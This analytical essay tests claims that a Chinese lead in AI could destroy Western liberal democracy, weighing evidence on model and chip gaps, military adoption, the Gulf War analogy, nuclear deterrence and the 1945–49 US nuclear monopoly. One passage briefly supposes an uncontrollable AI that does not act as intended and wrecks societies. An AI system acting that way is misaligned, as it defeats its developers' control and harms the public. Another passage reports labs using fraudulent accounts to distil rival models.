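# Would Chinese control of advanced AI ruin Western civilisation? The claims and the evidence

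## The claim, its terms and the scenarios behind it

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence. Companies in both build large general-purpose models, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Since October 2022, the US government has sharply restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Company leaders, officials and writers, most of them American, have argued that the liberal societies of the West might not survive if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China, led the world in advanced AI. They do not all mean the same thing by this claim, which people have used to argue for export controls, military contracts and looser regulation at home.

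### What its proponents have said

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made an early and blunt version of the claim on 6 June 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay against what he saw as a moral panic about AI, he wrote, "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". The essay ended with "We win, they lose", Fortune (2023) reported. On a podcast the next month he asked whether the future would be "a free world or authoritarian world". The harm he described on the podcast was mainly to other countries. He expected Beijing to give fellow autocrats the means to run a "perpetual A.I.-enforced authoritarian state", according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says A.I. could eliminate the need for labor*.

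Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in June 2024. His essay series *Situational Awareness* argued that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to build human-level and then superhuman AI. Authoritarians, he wrote, "could use superintelligence for world conquest" and could then rule forever. But he acknowledged, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and said the party might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence. He based his fear on the party's record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong, and on the history of dictatorships in general.

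In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could let an autocracy repress its own people without relying on human enforcers, and that a country that alone possessed such AI could gain power over all the others. Together, these worries led him to "the alarming possibility of a global totalitarian dictatorship". He placed the CCP first among the actors he feared, ahead of democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies. But he wrote that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and he thought the odds of overcoming the risks were good if people acted carefully.

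Four months later his company published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026). In the good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and democracies set the rules. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones and "AI norms and rules are shaped by authoritarian regimes". Chinese military hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in most countries, and Chinese firms sell cheap AI to much of the developing world. The paper's opening summary mentions China "even overtaking America", but this doesn't happen in the scenario itself.

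In September 2026 American officials made the claim in starker and vaguer terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington on 8 September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He added that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", including the defence budget. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower AI development and agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He wrote that projects linked to the CCP would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". The education writer Stefan Bauschard quotes and disputes this passage in *The Race to What?* (2026). On 13 September President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", the Associated Press reported in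 *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all gave Amodei's essay general support. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 noted in *Chiny wbrew trendowi* that none of them addressed the essay's points about China, so their support for slowing down is not evidence that they share Amodei's view of a Chinese lead.

### Who and what the claim is about

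Few of these authors write about civilisation itself. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, comes closest. The fate of societies "founded on Western liberal principles", he argues, "hangs in the balance", and Beijing wants to put a "totalitarian template" in their place. The rest write about freedom, democracies or the free world. They fear for liberal democracy more than for a religion, a literature or a way of life. Liberal democracy is a political system with competitive elections, civil liberties, independent courts and limits on government.

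The West means the established liberal democracies of Europe, North America and Australasia. Authors draw the boundary differently, and Anthropic's paper counts Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the democracies. The difference matters because China claims Taiwan and might one day take it without any change in how Canada or France governs itself. A warning about "democracies" could therefore come true even if one about the West did not.

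The claim concerns either powerful AI or superintelligence. Powerful AI matches or beats top human experts at most intellectual work and can run as many fast copies. Amodei's definition is a little stricter. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Superintelligence is AI far beyond any human, such as the billions of automated scientists Aschenbrenner imagines. Someone who thinks superintelligence is remote can therefore set Aschenbrenner's argument aside and still have reason to worry about Anthropic's.

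In this claim, "Chinese control" has to mean that China's government can direct what the leading systems do and can keep equally good ones out of others' hands. A Chinese company might have the world's best model without the CCP directing how anyone uses it. Anthropic treats Chinese labs as under the party's "jurisdiction and control", and a one-party state can give orders to firms on its own territory. But many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and Beijing does not decide what a copy on a foreign server does.

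An AI lead is how far one country's best AI is ahead of another's, usually measured in months. Bauschard objects that this hides the important question of what the lead is in. One country may have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. In his view, a lead matters only as "a material capability difference that changes what one side can do to the other". That seems right, and a count of months measures that difference poorly. A six-month lead in finding software flaws could be very serious if the other side cannot patch its systems, but trivial if it can.

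### Three meanings of ruin

Ruin can mean a setback, subordination or permanent loss.

In a setback, the West loses wealth, influence or allies but keeps its institutions. Anthropic's bad scenario is a serious setback in which no Western government falls. Chinese firms gain markets, the balance of power shifts towards Beijing, and democracies "enjoy no security advantages over China in AI", despite having developed the technology first. The company rejects the idea of a race that one side wins for good, and expects a continuing contest over rules and norms. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, describes world conquest, although he and Anthropic both urge America to stay ahead.

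Subordination is a worse scenario, in which Western states keep their own governments but must follow Beijing on major matters, such as which countries they arm or trade with. Amodei's September sentence describes the means for it, since a state able to dominate democracies militarily might only have to threaten them. Bessent's remark probably belongs here or with a worse scenario, because a country whose defence budget cannot protect it can hardly refuse demands. But he did not describe what would happen. His phrase "no day after tomorrow" is too vague to place with any confidence, and Trump's is even vaguer.

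Permanent loss means that liberal democracy ends across the West and nobody can restore it. Aschenbrenner thinks this is at stake. Amodei's global dictatorship would be the same outcome, but he presents it as something to prevent and declines to call it likely. Herman's "totalitarian template" also suggests this outcome. Andreessen's position is the hardest to classify. The enduring AI-run tyrannies he describes belong to other authoritarian rulers, and on a plain reading the West ends up outnumbered and less influential, which is a setback. But he also presents a choice between a free world and an authoritarian one, which invites a stronger reading.

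The differences matter because evidence for the claim in one sense does little to support it in another. Chinese data centres across Africa and Latin America would support the setback claim but would be almost no evidence about whether Germany will still hold elections. People arguing about this also fairly often make the reverse mistake of concluding that a Chinese lead would be harmless because a world dictatorship is far-fetched.

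### Three positions China might hold

The authors also imagine China in different positions, and the position decides which dangers are even possible.

In the sole-lead scenario, China has powerful AI or superintelligence, and nobody else has anything equal for long enough that China can use its advantage. The most frightening passages all assume this. Amodei makes the condition explicit in his January essay, where the victims cannot defend themselves because they lack "equivalent capabilities", and he compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. Aschenbrenner described how China might gain such a lead after starting behind. It could build power stations and computing clusters faster than the United States, steal the key algorithms or a finished model from poorly guarded American labs, and then proceed less cautiously during the period when AI improves AI.

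A decisive strategic advantage is superiority so great that its holder could overpower all rivals if it chose. How long a lead would have to be to provide one depends on how fast AI advances. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years might give a military edge like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, and that "mere months" could be enough if progress accelerated sharply.

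Under rough parity, each side stays within a few months of the other. It is then much harder to explain how one could conquer the other, because the defender has nearly the same tools, but other dangers remain. Anthropic expects that companies in a close race would release models with less testing, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Aschenbrenner, who also warns of conquest, says "the greatest risks" come with a tight race, because neither side could stop to check its systems without the other pulling ahead. Amodei adds that evenly matched powers might each repress their own populations, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. That repression would reach the West only if Western governments did the same.

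China might also trail in models but lead in adoption and industry. Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each society's political resilience through the economic change. It considers intelligence the most important, but accepts that faster adoption and cheap exports could bring China advantages that "overcome an intelligence deficit". It gives the example of a network of Huawei and Alibaba data centres that runs second-tier models on older chips but is cheap and good enough for customers in poorer countries. The main reason to expect China to trail is that it has less compute, the chips and processing capacity used to train and run AI. One analysis that Anthropic cites estimated that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026.

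Chinese policy fits this picture fairly well. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the AI news site Transformer, reports that the government's AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI applications through the economy and doesn't mention superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, which puts the current situation somewhere between parity and China trailing.

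### The five steps

Any of these positions could end liberal democracy only through a chain of events, which short statements of the claim tend to compress. The full chain is as follows.

1. Lead: China gains a lead in powerful AI, or an equivalent advantage through adoption and industry.
2. Power: the advantage gives China power over other countries that they cannot offset.
3. Hostile use: China's leaders use that power against liberal societies.
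4. Political collapse: those societies lose their political systems, and not merely money, territory or influence.
5. Permanence: the loss lasts, because nobody can any longer remove the rulers or values in place. Writers on AI call this lock-in.

The strongest version of the claim requires all five steps. If Western defences offset the lead, the result is a commercial setback. If Beijing gains overwhelming power but leaves other countries alone, they may be anxious but they still govern themselves. If it threatens Western governments and they comply, they are subordinate but may go on holding elections for decades. A collapse that a later generation reverses would be a catastrophe but not a permanent loss. Permanent loss by this route can therefore be no more probable than the least probable step, however good the evidence for the other four. A setback requires much less, because cheap Chinese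 AI could take markets from Western firms even if nobody in Beijing wished the West harm.

The steps depend on one another, which partly supports those who fear the worst. AI strong enough to defeat a nuclear-armed alliance might well be strong enough to keep a government in power indefinitely. A sceptic therefore cannot treat the steps as independent and multiply their probabilities.

Of the longer statements, Aschenbrenner's is the only one that argues for the whole chain as a danger to the West in particular.

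| | Lead | Power | Hostile use | Political collapse | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | Follows if the West holds back | Through networks, loans and apps abroad | Asserted | Left open | Only for other autocracies |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | Argued: construction and theft | Argued: military | Inferred from the CCP's record | Argued | Argued |
| Amodei, January 2026 | China the likeliest to overtake | Argued: military, surveillance, propaganda | Inferred from repression at home | Possible | Possible |
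| Anthropic, May 2026 | Near-parity | Partial: hacking and market influence | Hacking, and repression at home and abroad | Absent | Absent |

Bauschard makes a similar complaint, using the debating term "incomplete link chain" for a case with missing steps. He argues that Amodei moves straight from an authoritarian China with a possible lead to military domination, and leaves out the factories, minerals, energy, training and alliances that turn software into power. But he agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. His criticism fits the brief September passage better than the January essay, in which Amodei describes drones, surveillance and propaganda at some length and answers objections about nuclear deterrence and countermeasures.

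In the September passage, Amodei also fears that CCP-linked projects would run "alignment risks", meaning that their developers might fail to make the AI act as intended. This risk falls outside the chain because an uncontrollable Chinese system could wreck Western societies without any hostile decision in Beijing. An uncontrollable American system could do the same, so the risk is a weak basis for a claim about China in particular.

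### Who gains from the claim

Transformer traces the argument's use in Washington to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's usual name for AI with human-level ability in all areas) and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

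Defence suppliers made the same case for military spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over roughly this period, the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Scale AI, whose chief executive had warned Congress about Chinese military AI, received one worth $249 million. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more federal money and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Broad export controls followed in October 2022.

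Investors and AI companies also cited the rivalry with China when opposing rules on the industry. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing, on the ground that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the Trump administration's AI plan, and used the rivalry to argue for relief from copyright restrictions on training data, among other requests. Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, the things he had urged America to build. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

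Andreessen has spoken openly about how well the argument works. In July 2023 he said that officials who start out hostile to technology companies change their tone once China comes up: "It's a completely different conversation" (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). The September 2026 statements also served immediate purposes. Bessent seemed to be addressing Americans who oppose data centres near their homes, and Trump was playing down the need to regulate.

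The people who invoke China want different things, so no single interest explains the claim's popularity. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls "misguided" and holds that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Andreessen used the threat to argue against safety rules, while Amodei now asks for limits that would bind his own company. Each position makes some commercial sense. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed that the industry slow down, but is willing to grant that the concern is genuine.

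The critics have interests too. China Daily is an English-language newspaper owned by the CCP, whose conduct is in dispute. It dismissed Amodei's essay as a move "to blunt China's AI advance", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and supported research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's China policy.

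A motive can explain why someone repeats a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. A speaker's interests should matter most when the public has to take their word for something, such as a company's private estimate of how soon powerful AI will arrive or an official's summary of secret intelligence. Altman's Manhattan Project assertion was a claim of this kind. Interests should matter much less when people can inspect the reasoning. Aschenbrenner's fund stands to gain if the building programme he called for goes ahead, but his investments don't affect whether a year's lead would let one nuclear power disarm another, which depends on sensors, submarines and missiles.

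## Whether an AI lead would give China military dominance

At the end of 2026, China's best AI models trail the best American ones by four to nine months, depending on who measures and how, and China has a fraction of America's chips. To gain military dominance through AI, China would have to overtake America, and its lead would have to let it defeat or disarm other states. There is decent evidence on whether China could overtake, but arguments about what a lead would do for its armed forces have to rest on physics, how militaries adopt technology and a few historical cases.

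### Where China stands

In May Anthropic said American models were "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones, and independent measurements support this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. American models have held the top spot since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model, released in June, roughly equal to one that OpenAI had released six months earlier. The gap in hacking skills was closer to four months. By late November Chinese labs were at risk of falling up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall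 behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, calculated in October that top Chinese models scored only 3% below their American rivals, down from 15% early in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The calculation used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best 83.4. A small gap in scores can hide a large gap in ability, because nearly every good model passes the easier tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview both scored 95% or more on problems from a high-school mathematics tournament. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

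Still, the gap may have been smaller than usual for part of this year. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, a category in which Chinese labs are strong, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) noted that it was ninth by mid-September.

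China is much further behind in chips. Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei's output will be 4% of Nvidia's this year and 2% in 2027. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, so its figures need checking, but Epoch AI's own estimate, based on the supply of memory chips, supports them. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million, with each Nvidia chip about seven times as powerful on paper. That puts the combined computing power of Huawei's chips at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's uncertainty range. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that feed data to the processor, which Chinese firms cannot yet make in quantity. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made that year, its output would reach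 only about 11%.

But Huawei's output is a poor measure of China's total compute, because Chinese labs also use American chips that they bought before the controls, smuggled in or rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 was probably smuggled. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two analysts separately estimated China's total, one by counting chips and the other by estimating workloads. Their results were equivalent to 2.7 and 2.8 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million.

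The gap in revenue is just as large. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### How China could take the lead

The theft that Aschenbrenner feared would be the quickest way for China to catch up, since it would not need to train its own model. But a stolen model would only let China match the American one, and the side with more chips could run more copies and improve them faster. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, China steals secrets and models yet remains three to six months behind through 2028. The group's *Why America Wins* attributes this lag to China having less compute. The gap is so small only because the group assumes that China pools most of its chips in a single national project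 with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American project has 15 to 20%. If China concentrated its chips much better than America did, it could catch up or move ahead.

Chinese labs also copy by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of aggressive and targeted distillation of American models. According to Anthropic, the labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers. Distillation is a cheap way to follow the leading labs but a poor way to overtake them, since a lab can only copy a model that already exists.

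Washington could also give some of its advantage away. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for that market, according to McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. Shipments then stalled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Chinese firms can also get round the controls legally, because American law restricts the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models this way in data centres in Southeast Asia. Anthropic wants to close such gaps and cites an estimate that America would then have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has published the opposite advice, on the grounds that extending chip controls to third countries would mostly isolate American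 companies from the world market.

Over a longer period, China could build more computing capacity than the United States. It generates about twice as much electricity, and Aschenbrenner expected power to limit the largest computing clusters. At present, chips are the tighter limit. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China cannot turn spare electricity into useful computing without advanced chips and memory, and that industry already uses almost two-thirds of the country's power. The AI Futures Project still thinks China may make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls poorly, though strict enforcement could delay this until the late 2030s. The group accepts that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period in AI comes that late.

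China has the best chance of overtaking America if AI develops slowly enough for the Chinese chip industry to catch up, but slow development also makes a lead of some months less valuable. If AI develops very fast, a short lead could matter enormously, but America is more likely to hold it because it has more chips. China could still gain the lead in that case if it stole a model at the right moment and pooled its compute, or if America chose to slow down by more than the length of its lead. A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, would probably not help China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply.

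AI that does AI research could make any lead grow. Each generation of models would help to design the next, and Amodei fears "a runaway advantage" for whoever starts this loop first. The speed of the loop depends on chips as well as ideas, because researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments. The AI Futures Project modelled a lab whose research workforce grew a thousandfold, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers. Progress became only 25 times faster, because the experiments had to share limited computing power. On that model, China would gain very little from having two to four times as many talented people as America. The loop therefore favours the United States for now, because it has more compute. If China gained that advantage first, the loop would favour China, and America might find it very hard to catch up. Leaks make it harder for either country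 to keep a lead. Companies learn from each other's papers and products and hire each other's staff, which is partly why all the main developers have stayed within about a year of one another.

### What a lead in months is worth

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the length doubles every *d* months, a country with a lead of *L* months has models that can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as its rival's models can. The table also shows the ratio for a doubling time of seven months, METR's estimate from early 2025.

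| Lead | Ratio if doubling takes 3.6 months | Follower's task length when the leader reaches 27 hours | Ratio if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 4 | 7 hours | 2 |
| 12 months | about 10 | 2.7 hours | about 3 |
| 24 months | about 100 | 16 minutes | about 11 |

A lead of the same number of months therefore matters more as progress speeds up. This is the best numerical support for Aschenbrenner's view that a short lead could be decisive, though the calculation assumes that both countries improve at the same rate and that the trend continues throughout the lead.

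Task length doesn't measure military power, however. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have answers that a computer can check. The measure also allows the model to fail half the time, and a missile crew needs to be much more reliable than that. A model that can do a hundred hours of engineering on its own doesn't produce a hundred times as many missiles as one that can do a single hour. Somebody still has to build the factory, test the weapon, train the unit and supply it.

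In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior American security officials for OpenAI and often heard that adoption would be the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". The Anthropic paper takes the opposite view, that a state could deploy a new AI skill "in weeks, not years". Both can be right, because an army that already has drones and hackers can install software for guiding the drones or finding flaws in enemy networks almost at once, while new submarines take decades.

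China could turn an AI lead into power fastest through hacking. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April before any wider release, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have exploited those bugs before anyone else knew of them. The advantage would have shrunk as defenders found and fixed the bugs, so the damage would have depended on how much the attackers did in the meantime.

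Pruet and colleagues also describe how a small lead in planning ability might make little difference in war until it passes a certain point, and then make a large one. Some plans contain traps, moves that look good until several steps later, and a side that plans further ahead can set traps that its opponent cannot see. The argument is plausible for logistics and manoeuvre, but nobody has shown how often real campaigns depend on such traps.

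### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner's main historical example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. *Situational Awareness* describes an Iraqi army that was the fourth largest in the world, was dug in, and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and guns. The coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, stealth and tank sights.

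Aschenbrenner gets from a lead of decades to a lead of months by assuming that superintelligence would fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. Weapons would then improve at least ten times as fast as they do now, and a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of progress at today's pace. At ten times that pace, reversing today's seven-month gap would give China an advantage of about six years. Differences of that size are ordinary between modern armed forces, many of which fly several generations of aircraft at once. The Gulf War comparison therefore applies to a lead of years. For a lead of months to have the same effect, progress would have to be much faster still, which Aschenbrenner thinks is possible.

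The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that losses in the 1991 Gulf War were so one-sided because the US-led coalition used advanced weapons against badly trained opponents. Iraqi units piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in properly, which revealed their positions and gave no protection. Their sentries often failed to warn them of an attack. US Marines in older tanks, without the best sights or armour, also suffered very few losses. In Biddle's account, a more skilful defender facing the same weapons would have inflicted far heavier casualties.

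The coalition also had nearly six months to assemble its forces in Saudi ports that Iraq barely threatened. It then bombed for more than five weeks before attacking on the ground. It fought in open desert against a country that was under a United Nations embargo and that its former patron, the Soviet Union, did not defend. The main American tank had been in service for a decade, and its crews had trained with it for years. A country that had just invented such weapons would not have an army ready to use them within six months.

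The differences between Iraq and the Western alliance are even larger. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If it had had even a few, no government would have crowded half a million soldiers into a handful of ports and airfields within range of its missiles. The coalition won completely on the battlefield but stopped short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled for another 12 years. The American-led invasion of 2003 removed him, but a long insurgency followed. The 1991 war is good evidence that better technology, combined with skill, can destroy a conventional army, but it gives little support to the idea that a technological lead would let one nuclear power overthrow another.

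A Chinese lead might still decide a conventional war near China, which is perhaps the most plausible military danger. Better drones, targeting and cyberattacks could defeat the forces defending Taiwan, or push the American navy out of the western Pacific, without Beijing having to disarm anyone. Beijing may not want to try. A Chinese victory would be a disaster for Taiwan's democracy and a severe setback for Japan and the United States.

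### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

To dominate the West as a whole, China would have to overcome three nuclear-armed states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, France 290 and Britain 225. These weapons deter attack because their owners expect to be able to retaliate after an enemy strikes first, which is called a second strike. To gain a decisive strategic advantage over these states, China would have to take that ability away, and Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence probably could. In his account, better sensors would find the submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage the weapons and kill the commanders, and there would be thousands of interceptors for every missile that escaped.

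China wouldn't need AI to find America's land-based missiles, which sit in about 400 silos at publicly known locations. Warheads launched from China would arrive in about half an hour, and the American missiles would survive only if the president launched them before then. Russia, China and North Korea are the main users of mobile launchers, which hide by moving around. Better tracking of these launchers would therefore threaten China's own deterrent more than any Western one. The crucial problem for a Chinese attack on the West would be finding the submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

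Submarines are hard to find because radio waves and light travel badly through seawater, the ocean is noisy and modern boats are very quiet. AI can help pick out faint signals and combine readings from different instruments. Pruet and colleagues add that AI might help discover materials for far more sensitive magnetic detectors, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. They imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. The field would then make about a century's progress by 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned new missile submarines had made its first deployment.

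Submarines are hard to detect magnetically because the disturbance they create fades with the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times as sensitive reaches only ten times as far. An attacker would need huge numbers of sensors spread across the oceans, including waters close to the American, British and French coasts, where those navies could notice and remove them.

An attacker would also have to find every submarine at once. Suppose ten missile submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker sinks all ten only 60% of the time. At 99% per submarine, it sinks them all 90% of the time, which still leaves a one in ten chance that at least one survives, with 20 missiles and perhaps 90 warheads. The chances might not be independent, because a new kind of sensor could find all the submarines together,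 or a single unexpected countermeasure could make it miss them all.

**Stopping the missiles.** Missile defences would have to stop any nuclear missiles that survived a first strike. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders said they stopped 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. More than half were slow drones, and Israel reported stopping somewhat under 90% of the faster ballistic missiles that Iran fired in June 2025. That is a great success against conventional warheads. But if one submarine launched 90 nuclear warheads and a defence stopped 90% of them, nine would get through, each able to destroy the centre of a city.

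Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories could produce interceptors in overwhelming numbers. China, the world's largest manufacturer, would be better placed than any other country to build them. But production would take time, and satellites could detect much of it. The other side could respond with decoys, more warheads or weapons that arrive by a different route, such as cruise missiles and smuggled bombs.

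**Attacking the chain of command.** A cyberattack might stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. Nuclear command networks are largely separate from the internet and have several backups, including aircraft that can pass on orders if centres on the ground are lost. Britain's submarines also carry handwritten letters from the prime minister, which hackers cannot alter, for use if the government has been destroyed. The risk is still real because governments are adding digital equipment to these networks as they modernise them. But if an attack failed, the attacker would find out only when the missiles arrived. It would struggle to predict the result because it could not rehearse on the real system without risking discovery.

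Amodei is less definite than Aschenbrenner. In the January essay, he was unsure whether nuclear weapons would still reliably deter a state that had AI this powerful. He mentioned that it could detect submarines, run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear forces, or carry out cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches. Disabling those satellites would endanger the silos most, since submarines do not depend on early warning to survive. He accepted that none of this may be feasible, but thought the stakes were too high to assume so.

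*The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, Foreign Affairs, 2025) argues that AI is unlikely to make missile defence, a disarming first strike or an attack on command systems reliable enough to end deterrence. Defenders can use AI too, and can hide, harden and multiply their weapons. An attacker's leaders would need to be nearly certain that everything would work the first time, because a small failure could lead to the destruction of their own cities. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani do expect fear of such a breakthrough to cause trouble, since it could push governments to build more weapons or keep them ready to launch at shorter notice.

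Their case is strong for the AI that exists now and for a lead of less than a year. It is weaker against several years of work by billions of superhuman scientists, because we can infer little from today's limits on sensors about weapons that nobody has yet invented. Aschenbrenner could be right about that world, but his scenario requires a lead of years, enough time to build the new weapons in quantity, and opponents who let it happen, which they might not. Pruet and colleagues note that if AI seems likely to bring a sudden decisive advantage, the side that is behind has a reason to attack its rival's AI programme before the advantage arrives. That would make the period when China was overtaking its rivals very dangerous, but it also makes uncontested Chinese dominance less likely.

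Amodei also raises the possibility that a country might lose its independence through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Nuclear weapons deter invasion and bombardment much better than they deter hacking, bribery or persuasion. Evidence for this kind of domination would have to come from politics and economics rather than from comparisons of military forces.

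### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for the sole-lead scenario is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons.

The United States did gain from its monopoly. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much, because the Soviet Union declared war the same week and Japan was already under blockade. American bombs may also have discouraged a Soviet advance into Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have ordered one.

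The United States could not impose its will on the Soviet Union, however. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy on terms that would have kept the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and Moscow refused. Communist governments took full control across Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift defeated the blockade. Mao's forces won the civil war in China in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August, helped by spies in the American programme. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

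One reason is that the advantage was smaller than it looked. America had only about nine bombs in 1946 and around 50 by mid-1948, and few aircraft able to deliver them. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender. The Red Army might meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. The United States also held back by choice. Some Americans urged a preventive war, but the government never adopted the idea.

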